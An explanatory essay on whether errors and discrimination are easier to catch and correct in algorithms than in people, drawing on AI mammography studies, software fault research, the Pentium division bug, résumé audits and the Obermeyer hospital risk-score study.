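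However, someone still has to decide who is right when the readers disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied this step with the same AI system and 45,602 women from two London centres. They asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate cases as they would at work. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, cases needing arbitration rose from 891 with two human readers to 2,158 with one human and the AI.

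Most of the arbitrated cases involved women without cancer, but the AI also flagged some cancers that both human readers had missed. At least one reader recommended recall for 15.4% of the women whose cancer appeared between screenings when both readers were human, and for 32.4% when the AI was the second reader. Arbiters rejected most of these recommendations, which lowered the figures to 5.9% and 8.8%. The pattern was similar for cancers found at the next screening. Across all cancers, the final detection rates were nearly the same, at 48.0% with two humans and 49.2% with the AI. Both rates are low because they include cancers found up to 39 months later.

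The arbiters had reasons to be sceptical of the AI. They overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, but also on 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had wrongly flagged for recall. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had failed to locate it in 36 of them. The arbiters could also compare many of the mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse.

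A Swedish trial suggests that radiologists may give too little weight to an AI's flags. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) compared different combinations of readers on the same women. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and an AI system found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis of the meetings in which radiologists discussed flagged mammograms. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag. A thousand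 AI-only flags therefore led to about ten cancer diagnoses and a thousand single-radiologist flags to about five, although the radiologists acted on the AI's flags only a third as often. They may have dismissed other cancers that the AI had flagged, but the investigators had not yet followed the women for long enough to know.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) provide the largest randomised evidence, from 105,934 Swedish women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They tested a different arrangement, in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. Half of the women were screened this way. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with this support and 73.8% with two unaided readers, with the same rate of false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI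 can improve screening, but it doesn't measure the value of an independent second opinion, because the radiologists had the AI's help while reading. England began a trial of AI-assisted screening in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What reference answers change

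The formula for second opinions assumes that nobody knows the right answers. A checker with reference answers can find errors even when both opinions agree, so noisy errors are no longer easier to catch.

Suppose a decider gets a share *s* of cases wrong, and an inspector compares randomly chosen decisions with reference answers. Each check has a probability of 1 − *s* of finding nothing wrong, so *n* checks all find nothing with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

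1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, checking 300 cases drawn at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The chance is the same whether a program always fails on the same 1% of cases or a person slips at random on 1% of them, because each case drawn is equally likely to be a failure.

The formula also shows how hard rare failures are to find. The flawed Pentium chip got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so an inspector would have needed some 27 billion random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. Repeatability wouldn't have helped. It would even have been a slight disadvantage if the inspector had reused test cases, because a deterministic program that passes a test once will pass it every time, while a person who slips at random might fail on the second attempt.

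Repeatability helps once a failure has been found. If the inspector reruns the case, the program will fail again, and the inspector can change one detail at a time until it succeeds. Software engineers rely heavily on reproducing faults this way. But a person who slips at random on 1% of cases will probably get the same case right the second time, leaving the inspector little to investigate.

If the errors also follow a pattern, finding one can help an inspector find more. Suppose that 2% of houses have a converted attic, and a formula misprices half of those houses and no others. Its failure rate is 1%, so ten random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding a failure. Once the inspector has found one and suspects the attic, ten checks of other houses with converted attics are almost certain to find another. If the failures had nothing visible in common, finding one would not help the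 inspector find others.

Good reference answers can take a long time to get. The studies of old mammograms by Kelly and colleagues and Warren and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up, and a hospital that has just installed an AI reader can't wait that long to find out whether it works. Kelly and colleagues had this problem when they ran the Google system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect care. They had set the recall threshold using older mammograms. Since they didn't yet know who had cancer, they monitored how many women the AI flagged for recall.

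After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services running the sites, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. Comparing the AI with people revealed the problem before anyone could say which individual decisions were wrong. One likely cause was a newer model of X-ray machine. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also noted that human readers had become less likely to raise false alarms since 2016, and that the mix of patients had changed.

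The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. Their target was a rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. The first service met it, but the second, where the human rate was 4.7%, did not. The researchers could also apply the old threshold to the new mammograms to see how many women the AI would have recalled without the change. That comparison would be impossible with a radiologist who had been told to recall fewer women.

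## Do software engineers find repeatable faults easier to catch?

Software engineers have compared repeatable and intermittent errors for four decades. In their terms, a fault is a defect in a program or chip, and a failure is what goes wrong when the defect takes effect. Some faults cause a failure every time someone repeats the same steps. Others make a program crash once, after which it works normally even though nobody has changed the code. Engineers generally find repeatable faults much easier to diagnose, but it is less clear that they notice them sooner.

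### Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, popularised names for the two kinds. Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built machines that kept running when parts of them failed. A Bohrbug is solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom, and causes a failure on every retry. A Heisenbug, which alludes to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when someone tries again or looks closely. (Many later writers call faults that seem to behave chaotically "Mandelbugs", after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, and count Heisenbugs as one type.)

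A Heisenbug usually disappears on the second attempt because something the engineer can't see has changed since the first. Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, describe a program that requested memory when none was free. Another routine wrongly reported that the request had succeeded, so the program used an invalid address and its processor stopped. A backup copy on a second processor took over and had no trouble, probably because that processor had free memory. Under the original conditions, the faulty routine would have failed every time.

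Whether a fault counts as repeatable depends on what the engineer can hold constant. In 1991 a Patriot missile-defence system in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* that a rounding error had grown larger the longer the system ran. The error was deterministic, but a short test after a restart would not have revealed it.

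Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, which usually disappear when the operation is retried. By the time a product has gone through design reviews, testing and months or years of use, engineers have removed most of the faults that recur on every retry. The remaining faults appear only under unusual conditions, such as full storage or two operations happening in an unlucky order.

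To check this, Gray examined error logs for the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing, from several dozen systems. Tandem had built the spooler from pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only 1 of the 132 software faults was a Bohrbug.

### What the counts can and can't show

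Gray's result supports the claim about repeatable errors only indirectly. He counted faults that survived testing, so his result doesn't show how many faults of each kind the programmers originally made or how long engineers took to find them. The logs also contain only faults that a process detected. If the spooler had printed the same page wrongly every time without detecting a problem, Gray would not have counted that Bohrbug. He admitted that the conjecture was hard to quantify and called the log study "the one experiment I did".

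By 2007, published estimates of the intermittent share of faults found after release ranged from 15% to 80%. The low end comes from bug reports for open-source programs such as the Apache web server. The high end is close to the result of Lee and Iyer's study of Tandem machines in 1991, in which 138 of 169 software failures (82%) stopped only one processor while the rest of the system kept running.

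That 82% is a poor measure of Heisenbugs, though. Lee and Iyer found that the backup repeated the task without triggering the fault in only 40 of the 138 cases. In another 28, it never had to repeat the task, and in 22, the fault had stopped a processor that was running a backup. In 17 cases outside the 138, the backup took over and failed because of the same fault. So when the backup clearly repeated the task, the failure disappeared in 40 of 57 cases, or about 70%. This is still a majority, but far less than Gray's 131 out of 132.

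Space software doesn't fit the conjecture well either. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classified faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. According to Weiss and colleagues, 61.4% of the 520 faults were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were intermittent. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* (Chillarege, 2011) estimated that roughly 20% to 40% of a commercial product's faults were intermittent. That share seemed to fall as the product aged, whereas Gray's reasoning suggests it should rise. Chillarege cautioned against generalising from one product.

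All of these studies may undercount intermittent faults, because people are less likely to report a crash they can't repeat. Experienced Tandem engineers told Lee and Iyer that customers left about 80% of software failures unreported, and that most of the unreported failures had stopped only one processor. Developers also close reports they can't reproduce. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) collected 1,600 such reports, all marked "WORKSFORME", for parts of the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse. The counts therefore don't settle Gray's conjecture. The way engineers track down individual faults is better evidence that repeatability helps.

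### What repeatability makes easier

Weiss and colleagues call reproducibility "crucial" to eliminating a fault, because it lets an engineer test one hypothesis about the cause after another. The engineer can also pause the program and examine its state, although pausing may make a failure disappear if it depends on timing.

Suppose one line in a 1,000-line file crashes a program. If the crash is repeatable, the engineer can run the program on half the file, see which half contains the bad line, and divide that half again. Ten runs are enough to find the line. But if the line causes a crash in only 1% of runs, one successful run is almost no evidence that a half is harmless. The engineer would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash if the bad line is in that half, and would have to do this for up to ten rounds.

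Working programmers are familiar with this difference. *Notes on concurrency bugs*, a review of research on timing-dependent faults, reports that its author has spent more time on complex intermittent failures than on all other bugs combined, even though such failures are rare. In one case the review describes, a fault caused up to 15% of known crashes in the Chrome browser, and engineers searched for it for more than six months. Another team, unaware of the crashes, then found it in a 30-minute run of a tool that searches for unsafe access to shared memory. Although the fault was intermittent, it belonged to a recognisable class, so a tool designed for that class could find it without waiting for a failure.

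Engineers can also make some intermittent faults repeatable. In a 2008 study of four large programs, discussed in the same review, Lu and colleagues found that 96% of the timing faults they examined would recur if two particular parts of the program ran in a fixed order. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers could only analyse faults that someone had managed to reproduce. But tools can now record a run and replay it exactly, so an engineer who captures a failure once can study it as often as necessary.

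Repeatability also helps after the repair. Engineers commonly turn a failure into a regression test, which reruns the failing case whenever someone changes the program. If the fault is repeatable, one run shows whether the case works after the repair or after any later change. A single pass is weak evidence that a fault is gone if it appears in only 1% of runs. Developers of the MySQL database partly fixed one intermittent crash in 2004, but it returned and they fixed it again in 2008. Another repair caused a related problem in 2009, and the fix for that introduced a new fault that was found in 2011.

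Correcting a fault everywhere can take much longer than finding it, even if every copy of the software is identical. Of the 153 Tandem reports with a known software cause, 110 concerned faults that someone had already reported. Sometimes the engineers hadn't finished the repair, or it didn't work. But Lee and Iyer thought the main reason was probably that customers who hadn't yet had a problem were afraid to install a repair that might cause new ones.

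### Where repeatability doesn't help

A repeatable fault can survive for years in code that people rarely use. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists a failure from the first deployment of the F-22 fighter in 2007. The aircraft's computers crashed when it crossed the International Date Line, and it lost navigation and communication. No number of flights on one side of the line could have revealed the fault.

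Trying again doesn't fix a repeatable fault once it has taken effect. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have cleared only 4 of 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace, between 1962 and 2023. The list overstates how often restarting fails, because a fault that disappears after a restart is less likely to become a well-documented incident. But in 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so it may not have been obvious when to restart it.

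An identical backup doesn't help against a Bohrbug either. Gray noted that two processors executing the same instructions in step "will fail in exactly the same way". The second processor helps if the first one breaks, but not if the program contains a mistake. Independently written programs offer more protection, although they sometimes fail on the same cases.

### The Pentium division fault

Intel's faulty Pentium processor illustrates both sides of this question. Shirriff (2024) explains in *Intel's $475 million error* that the chip found successive digits of a quotient using a table with 2,048 entries, five of which contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Errors were rare because divisions reach those entries only after a very unlikely sequence of intermediate results.

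Intel released the Pentium chip in 1993, but its own testers didn't find the division fault until May 1994. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, points out that if engineers believe a table entry is unreachable, they won't write a test to reach it. Random tests don't depend on such beliefs. Pratt calculated that the chip could perform nine billion divisions in about 75 minutes, so the 27 billion needed for a 95% chance of hitting the fault would have taken less than four hours. Testers would also have had to check each answer, for instance by multiplying it by the divisor.

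Thomas Nicely, the mathematics professor who made the fault public, noticed it because he could compare results with other computers. Three different Pentiums gave the same wrong answer when they divided 1 by 824,633,702,441, while an older machine got it right. If Nicely had owned only Pentiums, repeating the division would have made the wrong answer look more trustworthy. *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* reports that even with the older machines, he needed about five months to trace the discrepancy to the new chip.

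After that, an outsider could diagnose the chip from its wrong answers, because the errors were repeatable and followed a pattern. Another investigator found 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong. Tim Coe, an engineer at a different company, noticed that most of them fitted a single formula and used this to work out how the chip divided. His simulation predicted most of the known errors and led him to much larger ones. For example, when a Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the answer was off by about one part in 16,000.

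Repeatability also made the fault hard to dismiss. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and thinks only Nicely noticed the fault in actual use. But any owner could enter the right two numbers and see a wrong answer, and a Pentium engineer suggested this explained the public outcry. Some of Intel's earlier 386 chips had multiplied incorrectly at certain temperatures and voltages, but that fault was unpredictable and the public soon forgot it.

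Because the errors followed a pattern, two programmers could write a workaround that recognised risky divisors and multiplied both numbers by a constant before dividing. Intel's permanent repair was to put a 2 in every unused entry of the table, so that no division could reach a wrongly empty one. Engineers could confirm this by inspecting the table, without testing billions of divisions. But no software update could change the table in chips already sold, and replacing them cost Intel $475 million.

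### Faults with no line of code to correct

A trained model is harder to repair than the Pentium's table. Its rules are stored in a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. If the model is deterministic, an engineer can still reproduce an error and look for its cause. Some AI models vary from run to run, which makes their errors harder to reproduce. Even with a deterministic model, the engineer may not find an equivalent of the Pentium's five bad entries, because many of the numbers contribute to each answer and any of them may also contribute to correct answers elsewhere.

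Ordinary software can also fail without containing a faulty line. Prokop attributed 40% of the 55 incidents to missing code, usually because nobody had anticipated the situation or written a requirement for it. Once engineers understand such a failure, though, they can write a rule for the whole class of cases and read it to check what it covers. They might correct a model by retraining it on more examples, but this can change its answers to unrelated cases. They might instead add a rule outside the model, which works only if they can describe the cases that need it. A regression test would still show whether the original error had gone, but the engineers would need new cases with reference answers to see what else had changed.

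## Is discrimination easier to find in an algorithm than in a group of people?

Mullainathan's claim rests on two audits, and the audit of employers took far more work than the audit of the hospital algorithm. Mullainathan compares the audit of employers to "a complex covert operation", and it ran for months before it produced any data. The audit of the algorithm needed "neither stealth nor resourcefulness". But the researchers had far better records of the algorithm's decisions than of the employers', so the difference in work is not purely due to the difference between people and machines.

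### Fictitious job applicants

If employers interview fewer Black applicants than white ones, a researcher with only survey data can't be sure why. The employers may be discriminating, or they may see differences in skill that the survey didn't record. Some researchers have sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. In a correspondence study, the researcher instead sends employers fictitious written applications that differ in only one trait, such as the applicant's name, and compares the responses.

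For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted the résumés of real job seekers in Boston and Chicago and used them to answer more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and similar jobs in 2001 and 2002. They sent most employers two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they chose at random which résumé got a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and which got a white-sounding one, such as Emily Walsh. They picked first names that were much more common among one race in birth records, then surveyed people in Chicago and dropped names like Jerome, which many people didn't recognise as distinctively Black.

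Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name therefore brought 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

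An audit like this has to be large because most applications get no response whatever the name on them. Suppose the true callback rates are *p*₁ = 0.0965 and *p*₂ = 0.0645. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

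The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The term in square brackets is 0.1475 and the squared gap is 0.001024, so the researcher needs about 1,130 applications in each group, or 2,260 in all. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent more than twice that number.

Even so, they could show only that employers discriminated on average. Employers called back more white than Black applicants for 111 of the 1,323 advertisements, and more Black than white applicants for 46. If none of the employers preferred Black applicants, those 46 results were due to chance, which probably produced a similar number in the other direction. Anyone who accused all 111 employers of discrimination would therefore have been wrong about perhaps 46 of them. For 83% of the advertisements, employers called back no one, so we can't tell from these results how those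 employers treat Black applicants.

### From employers in general to particular firms

Researchers can learn more about a particular firm by sending it many applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 companies that together employed about 15 million people. At each company, they aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs, all in different counties, and to send four pairs of applications for each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They left a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. After the first of five rounds, software submitted most of the applications.

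Employers contacted about 25% of the white applicants and 23% of the Black ones. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than in the earlier study, but the two samples of employers are too different to show whether discrimination has declined. Kline and colleagues estimated that the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination.

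Identifying those companies was still difficult. With 500 applicants of each race and average contact rates, a single company's gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points if every application were independent, which is larger than the average gap. The pairs reduce this uncertainty because both applicants seek the same job, but they don't remove it. Kline and colleagues therefore used the spread of results across all the companies to judge how much of each company's gap was likely to be real. They then named 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a cutoff chosen so that no more than 5% of the named companies, or about one, should be innocent.

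At least a fifth of the jobs sampled at those 23 companies involved discrimination, and each company's racial gap was fairly stable over time and from place to place, so a few rogue managers weren't responsible. Human discrimination followed a pattern at the company level, even though the response to any one application was hard to predict. A regulator could use results from some of a company's branches to predict what others would do.

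The study also shows that an average can conceal discrimination. Men and women were equally likely to hear from employers overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences cancelled out in the average. An audit with only a few applications per company would have missed this discrimination.

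Neither correspondence study could show why a particular employer discriminated. The researchers saw only who got a response, and Kline and colleagues couldn't be certain that a person had made the decision, because many large companies use software to screen applicants. They doubted that such software explained the differences between companies, since the gaps were similar whichever outside supplier ran a company's hiring website. Both studies measured only the first stage of hiring, so they would have missed discrimination at interviews.

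### A hospital algorithm that didn't use race

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had much more information in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race.

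Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3% of scores were automatically considered for the extra-care programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

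At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses might be misleading if some patients see doctors less often, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

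To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until no difference in health remained. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so 288 of every 1,000 places would have gone to different people.

The researchers could also find the cause, because they knew that the algorithm's builders had trained it to predict future health spending as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm was quite fair at predicting spending. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients with a given number of chronic illnesses cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting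 care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting their costs accurately.

This explains why an earlier evaluation could miss the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Cost was the wrong measure, so checking predicted spending against actual spending could not reveal the mistake, however many patients were included.

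Obermeyer and colleagues then changed only the prediction target. They trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked as most at risk.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of the group who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
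| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm's target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The selected group was also sicker, but accounted for less of the total spending. This experiment strongly supports the claim that discrimination is easier to diagnose in an algorithm than in a group of people, because nobody could have a hospital's staff assess the same patients again with a different goal and no memory of their earlier decisions.

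Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients with similar scores at random, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level of score.

The researchers published a synthetic version of their data so that others could check the results without seeing real patients' records. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) used it to show that spending misrepresented illness to very different degrees in patients who had enrolled in the programme and those who hadn't, though this probably doesn't affect the main findings. The paper also describes the number of chronic illnesses as an imperfect measure of need. To protect privacy, the published data leave out the patient details needed to retrain the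 algorithm, so even in this unusually open case outsiders could check the gap but couldn't repeat the experiment that explained it.

### What changing one detail can prove

Mullainathan's name test can prove that the name changed the result in a particular case if the hiring program always gives the same result for the same résumé. An employer's different responses to Emily and Lakisha prove much less, because the employer might have responded differently to two identical résumés with the name Emily.

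But one reversed decision doesn't show how often names matter. Suppose a hiring program invites 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% with Black-sounding names, and a Black-sounding name never helps. The name then decides the outcome for 3.2% of applicants. If an auditor runs 93 randomly chosen applications twice, once with each kind of name, there is a 95% chance that at least one decision will change, which would prove that the program sometimes uses the name. To estimate how often the name changes the decision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 1,190 applications, or 2,380 runs.

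A study of employers would need roughly 11,300 fictitious applications to reach the same precision. The program's auditor can see how it treats the same person under both names, while a researcher who writes to employers has to compare two groups and allow for chance differences between them. Repeatability therefore makes the audit of the program several times smaller, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for employers to call back.

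However, the test would have missed the discrimination in Mullainathan's other example, the hospital algorithm. The algorithm didn't use race, so an auditor who changed a patient's recorded race would have got the same score. Finding the discrimination required comparing the scores with the patients' health. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, similarly warn that experiments that change only a name can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of race are as easy to change.

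Language models complicate the test further. An employer can give one a whole résumé, including the name, and ask for a judgment in ordinary words. Employers increasingly use generative AI to guide hiring, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, warn that it might give weight to vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" that put some groups at a disadvantage, without explicitly considering race or sex. A name test might miss this because the résumé would contain the same evidence of leadership under either name.

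If the model chooses its words partly at random, a changed decision no longer proves that the name mattered. Suppose a model recommends a particular applicant in 60% of runs, whatever the name. If an auditor runs the résumé once as Emily and once as Lakisha, the two answers will differ 48% of the time. The auditor has to run each version repeatedly and compare the rates, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. If the model recommended Emily in 60% of runs and Lakisha in 50%, the sample-size formula gives about 385 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer can easily do those 770 runs to show how the model treats one particular résumé, whereas nobody could send an employer the same résumé that many times.

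The auditor also has to decide what else to hold constant. An employer may give the model a job description, ask it to score applicants separately or rank them together, or put several questions to it in one conversation. *Same Facts, Different Updates: Inference Setup Shapes LLM Behavior* (2026) examines the effect of asking several questions in one conversation, using models that help allocate medical care. It measures how a model's probabilities change within a conversation after the model has made a recommendation, then compares this with its answers when each question is asked separately. In hiring, a model might likewise treat Emily and Lakisha the same when an auditor submits one résumé at a time, but differently in the middle of an employer's long conversation. A name test is therefore good evidence only about the wording and setting that the auditor used, and an outside auditor may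 not know which ones the employer uses.

### Audits with and without records

Researchers have audited both people and algorithms, sometimes from the outside and sometimes using detailed records. Grouping the studies by the auditors' level of access separates the effect of access from the effect of whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions.

| | Without internal records | With detailed records |
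|---|---|---|
| People | Fictitious applications to employers (Bertrand and Mullainathan; Kline and colleagues) | Police officers' reports of stops (Jung and colleagues) |
| Algorithms | Fake users of websites and apps (studies reviewed by Bandy) | Hospital risk scores and medical records (Obermeyer and colleagues) |

Outside audits of algorithms can require as much deception as the résumé study did. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that companies or public bodies were using, such as search engines and advertising systems. Of these, 21 mainly concerned discrimination. Some auditors wrote programs that pretended to be users, which researchers call "sock puppets". Others paid real people to test a system or collected its answers automatically. Bandy also describes a riskier kind of sock puppet, whose actions change the system and may affect real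 people. Very few researchers could examine the code itself, and Bandy lists examining code among the methods that deserve more use.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Companies usually keep large algorithms secret, so most researchers can't see the training data or the prediction target. They can often document a gap between groups, but they can only guess at its cause. For outsiders, the cause of a gap may therefore be about as hard to find in a secret algorithm as in an employer's decisions.

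Records can make discrimination by people much easier to find. Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After each stop, officers had to fill in a standard form with the time, the place, the person's race, the reasons for the stop and whether they had frisked the person for weapons. Like the hospital study, this study used statistics and needed no fictitious people.

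Jung and colleagues wanted to measure what American lawyers call disparate impact, an unjustified harm to a group that may occur without anyone intending it or considering race. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many Black employees but had little to do with how well people did the job.

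The standard way to look for discrimination is to compare people of different races who are alike in every other recorded respect. This can hide a disparate impact. If the power company promoted everyone with a diploma and nobody without one, comparing Black and white employees with the same schooling would show no gap. Comparing them this way would mean assuming that the diploma rule was justified, which was the question in dispute.

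Jung and colleagues instead adjust for a single quantity, the risk or benefit that is supposed to justify the decision. For the police, this is the probability that the person has a weapon. They estimated it with a statistical model based on about a million stops from 2008 and 2009. They then applied the model to 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011 and fitted the equation

probability of a frisk = group term + *b* × estimated risk

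The difference between two groups' terms is the gap that risk doesn't justify. The researchers can use everything on the form to estimate risk, but a detail affects the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict a weapon.

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The standard comparison, which adjusts for everything on the form, reduces the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But that includes adjusting for reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. Jung and colleagues' method gives a gap of about 15 points, slightly more than the raw difference. White pedestrians were on average more likely to have a weapon, yet officers frisked them less.

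The main weakness is the estimate of risk, because officers saw things that they didn't record and the forms can't show whether people they didn't frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the result. The gaps remained large even if the estimates were wrong by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks turned up weapons. To judge how large an error was plausible, they removed 20 important items from the forms and estimated the risks again. The estimates changed by about 44% of the overall rate, slightly less than the error at which the gaps were still large.

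In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients who had the same score. Jung and colleagues did the reverse in the police study, comparing the treatment of people who posed the same risk. Both methods required a measure of what the decision was supposed to depend on, but they didn't require the decider to be consistent. The officers doubtless varied a great deal, but the random variation averaged out over more than a million stops, and the estimated gaps had standard errors below 0.2 percentage points. Jung and colleagues intend their method for decisions made by algorithms as well as people, including lending and hiring decisions.

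When records are good, discrimination is not obviously easier to notice in an algorithm than in a police force, but it is easier to diagnose. Jung and colleagues could identify recorded reasons that were poor predictors of weapons, but they couldn't rerun the same stops with officers who ignored furtive movements. Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain the algorithm and see exactly which patients the retrained version would have chosen.

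### Which is easier to correct?

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then trained a new version to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same patient information and statistical method. This reduced the excess to 7,758 illnesses, a fall of 84%.

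This is good evidence that the algorithm was correctable, but weaker evidence that anyone corrected it in use. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the manufacturer's data. Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 paper described putting an improved version into use as a goal. Later that year, Mullainathan wrote that the researchers and the manufacturer had both built prototypes. The researchers had also offered health systems free help building replacements, and there were "many takers", but he didn't report how those replacements performed or how many patients they reached.

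According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth the day after the study appeared. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the letter, in which the departments told the company to show that a product called Impact Pro wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Such a demand about one product can affect every hospital that uses it. However, the letter only opened an investigation and doesn't show that the algorithm was fixed.

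Once researchers had explained what to compare, others could look for the same fault in other algorithms. Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of discrimination to two of its own risk models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of a problem. The company has an interest in clearing its own product, so this result is less convincing than an independent audit. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani argued that developers should routinely run such tests before putting an algorithm into use.

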